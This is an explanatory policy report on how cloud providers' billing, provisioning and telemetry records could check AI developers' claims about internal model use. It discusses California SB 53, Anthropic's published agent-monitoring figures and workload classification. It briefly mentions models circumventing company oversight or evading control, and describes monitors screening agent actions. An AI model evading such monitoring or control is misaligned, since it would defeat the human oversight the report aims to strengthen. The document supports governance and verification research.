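# Cloud providers' records as evidence of how AI developers use their own models

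## What developers report about internal use, and why a second record matters

Internal use means an AI developer running its own models for its own work, such as writing software, carrying out research and testing its next model. It differs from serving customers, who reach a model through a chat product or a programming interface. Both involve much the same computing, mostly inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), but different people see the outputs. Customers notice when a model changes, and they can test it and publish what they find, whereas a developer's engineers can run an unreleased model without anyone outside the company knowing.

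Developers give regulators, auditors and the public some information about how they use their own models internally. Much of the computing for that use takes place on machines owned by cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Oracle, which keep their own records for their own reasons. Whether those records could confirm or contradict a developer's statements depends on what the developer discloses.

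### Renting accelerators

Advanced AI models run in data centres that house tens of thousands of accelerators, which are specialised chips such as GPUs and TPUs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent computing capacity because building a data centre takes a great deal of money up front and large operators enjoy economies of scale. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service, the customer gets remote access to the cloud provider's machines and decides what to run on them. The leading developers have close ties to the largest providers, known as hyperscalers. OpenAI is tied to Microsoft, and Anthropic to both Amazon and Google.

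Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, which is one accelerator for one hour. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that chip-hours can be converted into a total number of computing operations. If a developer rents 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, the total is 7.2 million chip-hours, whether the chips train a new model, answer customers' questions or run coding agents for the developer's own staff. The provider must keep its own count of chip-hours to send the bill, and it may also log which machines it assigned and how they ran.

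### What California requires

In September 2025, the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which brought developers' internal use of their models into American law. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are firms that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

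AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which requires such a developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or grave crime that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. Two of the framework's ten topics concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight.

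The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party but does not define "internal use" or "extensively", so much depends on the developer's own judgement. Developers owe a transparency report only when they deploy a model, not when they keep it inside the company. That report covers the model's intended uses and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments. The quarterly summary covers risk, and the act does not require it to include how many agents ran, for how long or on how many chips.

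The act forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. It is uncertain how far the ban covers usage figures. A false claim that a monitor checks every action an agent takes appears to be a statement about managing catastrophic risk. A wrong count of agents might not be, unless the developer used the count in a risk assessment.

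Catching a false statement requires a source other than the person who made it, and the act does little to provide one. It gives the Office no power of inspection and puts no duty on cloud providers. An earlier version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted text only requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties. According to a later Assembly analysis, the final amendments also added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

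Insiders are the main exception. The act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they take serious concerns to the Attorney General. Legislators also addressed verification in at least one provision, where they told the state's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify when it recommends changes to the act's definitions. But that instruction applies only to which firms and models the act covers, not to what those firms report.

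### What a published account looks like

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published far more about its internal use than California requires. In September 2026 it released Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. (An agent here is a model working through a task in many steps, taking actions as it goes.)

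Anthropic made headlines by reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the model does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic based these ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages.

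So the 26% is a share of work, as Anthropic rated it, not of computing. A task that Claude leads might occupy accelerators for a few minutes or for a week, so even an exact count of chip-hours would not yield the percentage.

Other figures are closer to what a machine could log. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, which affects how much hardware the company needs. The company says an automated monitor checked every action before it was executed. Of the more than a billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed from that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, about 50 of which went to humans. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power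 that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI itself drove. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, relays the company's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time but few chips.

The numbers are consistent with one another. If the billion decisions came from the same platform as the 30,000 agents, each agent made roughly 45 decisions an hour around the clock, which is believable for software doing engineering tasks. But this is a weak test, because both numbers come from Anthropic and a fault in its logging could distort both.

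Other accounts give outsiders less usable information. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that "according to our measurements" it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that total usage is rising rapidly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a sequence of periods: staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 handed whole files to coding agents.

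### Five kinds of claim

Statements like these mix several sorts of fact, and evidence for one sort may be useless for another. It helps to separate them.

| Kind of claim | What the developer is asserting | Example from Anthropic's September 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How much it ran its models | About 30,000 agents at any one time |
| Timing | When use began, grew or stopped | Under 1% of work AI-led in February, 26% in August |
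| Which model | Which model, in which version, did the work | "Claude" led the work |
| Purpose | What the work was for | About 6% of research computing went to safety |
| Safeguards applied | What checks the models ran under | A monitor screens every action before execution |

A single sentence often contains several of these. "Claude leads 26% of AI research and development as of August" includes a model, a purpose, a date and a quantity, and a sceptic could accept the first three and doubt the last. "Claude" is also imprecise because it refers to a family of models, so a regulator worried about one unreleased version would need to know which model was running.

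A developer's honest account can still mislead. "Most-used internal platform" leaves out agents on every other platform, and the split between safety and other research is based on one week. The underlying evidence can also be thin. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that this judgement rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff, because the model had already saturated most of the relevant tests.

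### A second reader and a second record

One remedy is to give outsiders access, and Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR has already carried out a high-access review. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its researchers saw non-public evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They were free to publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

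Evaluators inside the company can learn things that a cloud provider is unlikely to know, such as why a team ran a job and what it did with the result. They are probably the better source for some claims, especially claims about purpose. But they work largely from what the developer has recorded, and if the logs omit a platform, even a careful evaluator may miss it. A cloud provider measures usage itself in order to bill for it, so an omission in the developer's logs would not carry over into the provider's records.

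One can want such a record without distrusting developers. Heim and colleagues observe that visibility into frontier AI often relies on self-reporting, which may become less reliable as the incentives to obfuscate grow. An honest developer would also benefit, because it currently has few ways to show a doubtful regulator that its numbers are right.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal to give cloud providers a role in AI oversight dates from 2023 and came partly from cloud providers themselves. Egan and Heim write that Microsoft and AI researchers had already suggested a know-your-customer scheme, and they cite Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as calling for such techniques to make AI development more accountable. Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where banks must identify their clients before serving them.

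Egan and Heim turned the suggestion into a plan for the US government to address two problems. American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but nothing stopped a Chinese firm from renting the same chips remotely. The government also had no reliable way to learn who was building the most powerful models at home. They proposed a threshold, set in total computing operations, above which providers would verify customers' identities, keep records and report those who matched a government profile of high risk. Egan and Heim argued that the scheme could be effective without sacrificing privacy, because providers already hold usage data for each customer. In a footnote, they excluded inference from the paper's scope but allowed that overseeing it might become a policy tool later.

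A year later Heim and colleagues widened the plan and gave cloud providers four roles. As *securers*, providers protect models and data from theft and attack. As *record keepers*, they collect and keep high-level information on how customers use their infrastructure, which can also help investigators after an incident. As *verifiers*, they check facts about a customer, such as whether a training run crossed a reporting threshold. As *enforcers*, they restrict or cut off computing power for customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues compare these roles to those of airlines, which by law keep records on passengers, verify identities and sometimes deny boarding. They also worked through the US case using Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI.

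The authors expected that a provider could work out the type of a computing job, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computation it used, largely from information providers already have. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider could not determine finer details, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. One test of providers as record keepers is therefore how many of the five kinds of claim a job's type and amount of computation can help check.

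Heim and colleagues warn that an AI company should not escape the rules by classifying its usage as "internal provisions", and Egan and Heim suggest that large technology firms using their own computing power internally might keep similar records. In both passages, "internal" refers to who supplies the machines rather than what the machines are used for. A developer can use its own models internally on rented machines, and a firm that owns its data centres can use them to serve customers.

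Both papers dealt mainly with training runs, although Heim and colleagues also discuss deployed systems. A large training run suits this kind of oversight because it occupies many accelerators for a long time, and a regulator can compare its total computation with a threshold set in a rule. Internal use has no such threshold. Thousands of agents may start and stop throughout the day, possibly using the same kinds of chips, and even the same models, that serve paying customers. The proposals mainly used a provider's data to distinguish training from inference, which would still leave the developer's own agents grouped with its customers' requests.

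## What billing, provisioning and telemetry records contain

Cloud providers routinely create three kinds of record when they rent out machines. Billing records list what the provider charged a customer for, usually the type of hardware, the quantity and the time. Provisioning records show which machines the provider assigned to which customer account, where and when. Telemetry consists of measurements the provider collects while the machines run, such as power draw, network traffic and utilisation (the share of a chip's peak computing rate that the work uses).

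To find out what data providers hold, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of six companies, including AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft and the specialist AI provider CoreWeave. They also interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the data into five categories. Here, a "node" is a single computer, which may contain several accelerators, and a "cluster" is a group of linked nodes.

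| Category | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, by giving false details |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster level | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in performance |
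| Node level | Activity of an accelerator's cores and memory | Some do | Partly, in the same way and at a similar cost |
| Workload level | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers cannot normally inspect it |

Cluster-level and node-level data are both telemetry. According to the interviews, providers often already collected both and used them to understand customers' workloads and run their services more efficiently. The table has no separate row for provisioning, but the hardware a customer requested appears under billing.

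Six interviews are a small sample, and they are now more than two years old. Heim and colleagues also point out that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage. But providers do publish customer manuals, which offer a more recent check on the table.

### Billing records

The billing report that AWS offers customers can have up to 125 columns. AWS's *Line item details* defines the most relevant ones, which give the account that used the resource, the type of machine, the zone that hosted it, the start and end times, the amount of usage and the cost. Customers can also include an identifier for each machine. One line could show that a particular account ran a particular machine in Oregon between two and three o'clock on a given afternoon. If that type of machine contains eight accelerators, the line represents eight chip-hours.

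None of these fields identifies the AI model that ran or the reason for running it. The closest is the tag, a label that AWS customers define themselves and can use to break down their costs. A tag that reads "safety research" is the developer's own description, and appearing on Amazon's bill does not make it more reliable. The account number has a similar weakness because it shows which account used a machine, but the developer decides which teams share an account.

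The customer also chooses how much detail its report contains. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* lists settings for hourly, daily or monthly lines, and for itemising each machine or giving only a total for each service. Another setting divides the cost of one machine among the containers (separate packages of software) running on it, which could help to distinguish two teams' work. These settings change the customer's report but should not affect the metering behind it. Heim and colleagues judge that kind of data "highly difficult or impossible" for customers to alter.

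Even at the most detailed setting, each line covers an hour of one machine's use, and hundreds of short agent tasks could have started and finished in that hour without appearing separately.

Microsoft's bills have a similar structure. Its *FOCUS cost and usage details file schema* includes the start and end of each charge period, and a field for whether a charge is for the used or unused part of a discounted commitment. FOCUS is a billing format designed to work across providers, so an investigator could in principle compare one developer's bills from several clouds.

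Bills can change after the month ends. AWS refreshes its export at least once a day and may update it after the billing period closes, for instance to add a credit or refund. Anyone comparing a bill with a developer's figures would need to know the date of that version of the bill. Heim and colleagues found that providers keep data for as long as regulations or their own business require, and they list financial record-keeping among providers' legal obligations. Billing records are therefore likely to be kept longer than provisioning and telemetry records.

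### Paying for idle chips

Billed chip-hours measure use well when the customer rents machines on demand and returns them when the work is done. But large AI developers need to be sure that tens of thousands of accelerators will be available, so they have reason to reserve capacity in advance. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the agreed capacity even if some of it goes unused.

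Customers commit large sums in advance. CoreWeave reported a revenue backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, which included obligations it had yet to perform and other revenue it expected under committed contracts. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* also states that no single customer made up more than 35% of the backlog, down from 85% at the start of the year. These figures suggest that much of CoreWeave's billing will follow agreements that customers signed well before the work ran, though they do not show how any one contract treats idle machines.

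According to AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*, a customer with a standard reservation pays the normal hourly rate for the reserved machines whether or not it uses them. If it reserves 20 machines and runs 15, it pays for 15 active machines and 5 unused ones. AWS measures the reservation to the second, with a minimum of one minute, so the recorded duration is precise even when nothing is running. For another product, Capacity Blocks, AWS charges the full price upfront and bills it in the month of purchase, so the date of the charge may not match the date of the work.

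These bills still have some value as evidence because AWS can separate used capacity from unused capacity. In November 2025, AWS announced that its reports would label reserved capacity as Reserved, Used or Unused for each machine and each hour (AWS, 2025). Customers have to turn the labels on, and the data goes back only to 1 November 2025. The FinOps Foundation's *Capacity Reservation Status* defines an equivalent field in the FOCUS format, so other providers could supply the same information.

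In AWS's reports, reserved capacity counts as "used" when the customer has launched a machine in it, whether that machine is running hundreds of agents or sitting idle.

Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 machines with eight accelerators each for 30 days, and so pays for 5.76 million chip-hours, but launches only 900 of the machines, which run for the whole period. An AWS-style bill would list about 5.18 million chip-hours as used and 0.58 million as unused. Leaving aside discounts, the total charge would be the same as if the developer had launched all 1,000. If the chips in the 900 machines average 40% utilisation, they do as much computing as 2.07 million chip-hours at peak rate. The bill would not show this last figure, which best reflects how much the developer ran its models, so a developer could receive a large bill even if it used the chips very little.

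Large customers can also share a reservation across several accounts. Each account then pays for the capacity it uses, and by default the account that owns the reservation pays for the rest. The customer can instead assign the cost of the unused part to any account that shares the reservation (AWS, *Assign billing of your shared Amazon EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, 2024). A research team's account could be charged for machines that a product team left idle, for ordinary accounting reasons. An investigator who counted only total charges would then overstate the research team's use.

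### Provisioning records

When a customer asks for machines, the provider's management software finds suitable hardware, sets it up and assigns it to the customer's account. Heim and colleagues explain that the same software tracks which customer has which machine. This provisioning record is produced by the provider, not the customer.

Customers see a related log of the requests made from their accounts. On AWS, CloudTrail produces this log. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* says that the log is on by default and covers events such as creating, modifying or deleting a machine. An entry can include the action, the AWS service involved and the identity behind the request, which may be a person or software.

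The log comes in two forms that differ greatly as evidence. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes a 90-day event history that customers can search but not change, and that their other logging settings don't affect. To keep events for longer, a customer must set up its own log, either as files in storage it controls or in a searchable database. It can then filter out some types of event and set rules that automatically delete old files. If it uses the database, it can also stop and restart event collection.

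AWS offers a way to check whether a log file has changed since CloudTrail delivered it. This would detect a developer's later edits, but it would not recover events that the developer had chosen not to log. The settings of a customer-run log are therefore almost as important to an auditor as its contents.

Provisioning records are most useful for dating changes in capacity. If a developer doubles its fleet in March, the log should show many new machines that month. The records are much less useful for showing what happens between such changes. A developer could launch 1,000 machines in January and keep them running all year, using its own software to start and stop thousands of agents on them. Those agents are not AWS machines, so starting one doesn't necessarily add an entry to the provisioning log. By May, the January launches would have dropped out of the 90-day history, although the hourly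 billing lines would continue.

### Telemetry

A provider can measure a node's power draw and the traffic on its own network without installing anything where the customer's code runs. Other telemetry comes from software inside the customer's machines that reads counters built into the chips. These counters can show how busy the cores are and how fast data moves in and out of memory, which gives a much better estimate of the amount of computing done than power draw or network traffic. The most detailed counters separate operations by numerical precision, and Heim and colleagues described it as unusual for a provider to collect these on an individual customer.

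Specialist AI clouds now routinely collect a good deal of telemetry from inside their clusters. CoreWeave says it runs its own platform for gathering and storing telemetry, and that NVIDIA's chip-monitoring tool comes pre-installed on all servers in its managed service. A cluster component collects the GPU metrics automatically. CoreWeave's *More visibility, fewer issues* advertises a live view of the traffic between each node and outside internet addresses. Another CoreWeave tool inspects training jobs that span many machines and identifies the exact GPU or node slowing them down.

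CoreWeave markets these features as help for customers whose jobs fail or run slowly. The features also let a provider hold node-level data in bulk, which supports what interviewees told Heim and colleagues.

Crusoe, a similar cloud, collects measurements of GPUs, processors, memory, disks and networks every 60 seconds and keeps them for 30 days, according to its *CMK Telemetry*. One-minute readings can show when a cluster went from idle to busy, which an hourly bill cannot. Crusoe also lists logs from customers' containers. A program can write almost anything to its log, so a careless developer might leave the name of an unreleased model there. Heim and colleagues' finding that providers do not collect workload-level information fairly describes normal practice, but there are some exceptions, such as these logs.

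An organisation that runs its own monitoring system can set the retention period itself. NVIDIA's *Observability Stack Configuration* uses 90 days in its example.

Customers can influence telemetry more than billing, because telemetry depends on how their work runs. A developer could keep chips artificially busy, or spread a job out so that its traffic looked different. Heim and colleagues expect that most such changes would reduce performance, which wastes a lot of money on clusters of this size.

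### The customer's copy and the provider's copy

Much of what these manuals describe is a service to the customer. AWS delivers billing exports and customer-run CloudTrail logs to the customer's own storage. If a regulator asked the developer for "the AWS records", it might receive files that the developer had held for months, at a level of detail the developer had chosen. The same information straight from AWS would be better evidence, even if the two copies were identical.

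The distinction matters more because providers keep some records for only a short time. Suppose a developer's quarterly risk summary to California covers July to September, which is 92 days. On 1 October, a 90-day event history goes back only to 3 July, and Crusoe's 30 days of telemetry go back only to 1 September. If an official read the summary in November and had doubts about July, that month's event history and telemetry would be gone, and only the billing records would be likely to survive in full.

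Those periods, however, apply to the records that companies offer customers. A provider may keep its own copy for longer, or keep a condensed version such as daily averages. Public manuals don't describe what the provider's internal systems hold, so an investigator would have to ask the provider which records it still had, and would do well to ask early.

### How the rental arrangement changes what is visible

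Cloud providers usually sell virtual machines. The provider runs software called a hypervisor on each physical computer, and the hypervisor presents the customer with what looks like a separate computer. Because the provider creates and removes these machines itself, it has a record of each one, and it can measure their activity through the hypervisor. The hypervisor can even read a virtual machine's memory unless the customer adds further protection, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Providers mostly refrain from looking because of their policies and contracts.

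With bare metal, the customer rents the whole physical machine and is responsible for all the software on it. Heim and colleagues say that this makes it difficult for the provider to collect chip utilisation and similar counters. The provider still controls the network and can measure the machine's power use from outside.

SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of AI clouds, reports that CoreWeave uses bare-metal machines, whereas Crusoe and another rival, Nebius, add a virtual layer even though they too rent out whole machines. Yet CoreWeave collects chip-level metrics by default. It can do this because it supplies software along with the hardware, including the monitoring tools and the system that schedules customers' programs. The provider's access depends on whose software runs on the machine, and the term "bare metal" is only a rough guide to that. A developer with enough engineers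 and bargaining power could presumably insist on installing its own system from the ground up, which would leave the provider with only the outside measurements.

Some developers are large enough to fill an entire campus that a provider builds for them. Attribution is then easy, since all the power and traffic at the site belong to one customer. But the provisioning records may be very coarse, because a contract for a whole campus could leave the provider with a single assignment lasting several years instead of the entry for each machine that an ordinary cloud has. The developer's own scheduling software would assign machines to running coding agents or answering customers, and the provider might have no record of the split. Heim and colleagues make a related point about large AI workloads on dedicated machines, where the sharing that matters is among one customer's jobs rather than between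 customers.

In a managed service, by contrast, the provider runs the developer's model on its own systems and sells access to outside customers. To charge them, it has to count their requests or the amount of text they process, so it holds detailed records of use, but these records are about the outside customers. AWS leaves the machine identifier blank for charges such as API requests, so a customer's bill for a managed service would list requests, not chips. The machines running the service may belong to one of the provider's own accounts and never appear on the developer's bill.

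Subtracting a developer's public traffic from the total usage in its cloud account can underestimate internal use, because the share handled by a provider's managed service may already be missing from that account. Even without that share, the account mixes internal use with the developer's own customer traffic, and separating the two depends on what an observer can infer from the pattern of the work.

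### What encryption hides

An AI developer has strong reasons to keep its cloud provider from seeing its models, particularly if the provider builds competing ones. The developer's main secrets are its code, data and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model.

The first layer of protection is encrypting data in storage and in transit. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Microsoft and AWS let customers hold their own encryption keys, so that the provider has only encrypted files. But chips normally cannot do useful work on encrypted data, so the machine has to decrypt the weights before it runs the model, and an ordinary hypervisor could then read them.

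Confidential computing closes this gap by running the program in an isolated area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents stay hidden from the machine's operator. Gloria Z explains that the processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, with keys that no software can access. The hypervisor still manages memory, disks and devices, but it can read only ciphertext. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has a confidential computing mode, and the processor and the accelerator can encrypt the connection between them. Gloria Z considers support on accelerators less mature than on ordinary processors, and notes that the largest models do not fit inside one protected environment. For those models, a developer would have to protect a group of chips and the links between them.

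The provider can still tell that the machines are running. It has to assign them, so it knows how many there are, what type they are, where they are and whose account they are on. It also has to bill for the hours. Power meters still work, and network switches still carry a measurable volume of traffic between known points at known times, even though the provider cannot read it. Gloria Z adds that a program's memory access pattern also stays visible. Lu similarly distinguishes usage metrics, such as processing power and training time, from encrypted content, and argues that American law treats the two differently.

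Confidential computing should leave billing and provisioning records almost intact, but the provider may lose the most informative telemetry, which comes from inside the machine. A tool that reads a chip's counters has to run on or near a machine that the developer has deliberately closed off, and the developer may not want to allow it.

A trusted execution environment can also produce an attestation, a signed report from the chip that contains a fingerprint of the software loaded at the start. If a developer published the fingerprint of its agent system, including the monitor that checks each action, an attestation could show outsiders that a given machine had started with exactly that software. Ordinary cloud records contain no comparable evidence of which model ran or under what safeguards.

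Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such techniques in production. By June 2026, according to Gloria Z, Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the AI start-up Tinfoil were running services on this principle, mainly to prove to users that the companies could not read their data. Gloria Z thinks the biggest remaining problem is that outsiders cannot properly audit the hardware. A fingerprint is also meaningless to someone who does not know what the software does. A provider cannot work that out alone, so the developer would have to open its code to an auditor.

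## What the records show about capacity, type of work and purpose

An investigator who cannot see the developer's code has to work from ordinary cloud records. A provider can usually use these to put an upper limit on how much computation took place, and can often tell whether the job was training or inference. It is much harder to tell whether the output went to the developer's own staff or to its customers, because the hardware can be the same in both cases.

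### How much computation

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer used. The calculation has four terms:

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second it can perform under ideal conditions. A bill gives the number of chips, their model and how long the customer rented them, and the manufacturer publishes the peak rate. Utilisation does not appear on the bill, so someone has to assume or measure it. Heim and colleagues call an estimate "theoretical" if it rests on what the hardware could do, usually with an assumed utilisation, and "empirical" if it uses measurements from the hardware.

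In the earlier example, a developer reserves 1,000 machines with eight chips each for 30 days, launches 900 of them and averages 40% utilisation. If the chips are NVIDIA H100s, each has a peak rate of about 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) at the 16-bit precision common in training. Running every reserved chip at that rate for all 30 days would give 2.05 × 10^25 operations. The launched machines perform about 7.4 × 10^24, or 36% of that.

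The higher figure is still useful as an upper limit. If the developer had no other machines, it could not have completed a training run of 10^26 operations that month, whatever software it was running.

Numerical precision adds some uncertainty. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the bill does not show which the developer used.

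Small differences in these assumptions can change a policy. Heim and colleagues estimate in a footnote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations, which was the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. They do not state a peak rate. At 989 teraFLOP/s, the sum is:

60,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

That is more than 1.5 times the threshold. About 38,000 chips would reach the threshold in 90 days, or 60,000 chips in 57 days. The footnote's figure would be right if the peak rate were about 630 teraFLOP/s, or if utilisation were about 22%. The rest of the paper's argument doesn't depend on this figure, but a provider that screened only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss one with 40,000 that could cross the threshold in 90 days.

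### Measuring instead of assuming

The most direct way to measure utilisation is to read the counters inside each chip. The "GPU utilization" figure in NVIDIA's basic monitoring software is easy to misread, because it measures the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all. A chip can show 100% while performing a small fraction of the operations it is capable of.

This matters more for inference than for training. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch a lot of data from memory, so its speed is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. A utilisation of 34% may be reasonable for a training run but too high for running many coding agents, and Heim and colleagues note that utilisation during inference typically varies.

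A provider that cannot read the counters can estimate computation from power use, but power does not rise in proportion to computation. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta manages 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. They projected that lowering each chip's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut power by 17% but performance by only 5%. They also found that the sensors in Meta's racks consistently read too high, and they had to calibrate the readings against better sensors elsewhere in the building. Anyone who estimated operations from raw rack readings without knowing the power limit or the sensor correction could be far off.

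Some of the operations may also be useless. Meta runs a program that fills pauses in training with dummy calculations to keep the cluster's power draw level. The program uses the same parts of the chip as the real work and can draw nearly 800 watts per chip on its own. A counter of operations would presumably include these calculations. Heim and colleagues treat even measured totals as an upper limit because nobody can know that every operation contributed to the job.

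*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using compute accounting to check that a data centre's declared jobs add up to all the computing it did. This requires predicting a job's utilisation and power draw from a description of the job and the cluster, which the paper lists as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, an investigator can give a firm ceiling and a plausible range for the computing done, but not an exact total.

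### Telling training from inference

Training and inference both start with a forward pass, in which the model takes in text or other data and produces an output. Inference stops there, but training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's weights should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much as running the model on it.

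"Workload classification" means inferring the type of job from traces like these. The simplest method uses only information about the hardware. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network could be training a frontier model, but one that rents 200 could not. More precise methods use telemetry. The table shows the main signals, most of which Heim and colleagues discuss.

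| Signal | Large training run | Inference for customers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and network | Tens of thousands of chips linked together | Often many smaller groups | The same cluster can do either job |
| Load over minutes and hours | Fairly constant | Varies with demand | A long queue of agent tasks keeps inference steady |
| Traffic between machines | Repeating patterns that reflect how the job is divided | Usually lighter and less regular | The largest models span several machines even for inference |
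| Traffic with the outside | Little | Requests come in and answers go out | Staff requests may stay on a private network |
| Power | Regular dips when chips pause to exchange data | Usually lower and less regular | Operators smooth out the dips |

Training load is steady over minutes but fluctuates from second to second. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, the chips in a large run compute and pause at nearly the same time, and an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it pauses. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured swings from one second to tens of seconds apart, and calculates that 100,000 H100s moving together would swing by 66.7 megawatts. One-minute readings like those Crusoe keeps would miss most of this pattern.

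Swings of that size can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so operators have good reason to remove them. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's dummy calculations completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster's power draw, while reducing performance by less than 3%. EasyRider would smooth the swings with hardware in the rack, so the power drawn from the grid would change only gradually. Either method may remove the most distinctive signal from a whole site's power meter readings, although neither is meant to hide training from a regulator.

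### What experiments have found

An early benchmark was the MIT Supercloud dataset of 2022, which contains measurements from over 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on it reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten neural network architectures. They doubted the result would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

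Recent tests come closer to what a regulator would want to know. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether basic readings from a chip could show that it was training a model. They took nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as graphics and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier labelled 30-second stretches correctly 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training stretches and mistook 3.1% of the others for training.

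More of the classifier's flags would be wrong at those rates if training were rare. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a cluster only runs inference, but 50 of every 1,000 stretches are training. The classifier would flag about 49 of those 50, but also about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. A provider could reduce the problem by looking at many stretches of the same job before drawing a conclusion, as long as the classifier did not keep making the same mistake about that job.

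Rahman and Tajdari also showed why the readings have to follow a job over time. They tested 286 non-training set-ups on one type of chip and calculated how much arithmetic each performed per unit of data moved from memory. For 35% of the set-ups, the result fell within the range of training. An hourly average would also be weak evidence, because much of the useful information is in how the readings change over time.

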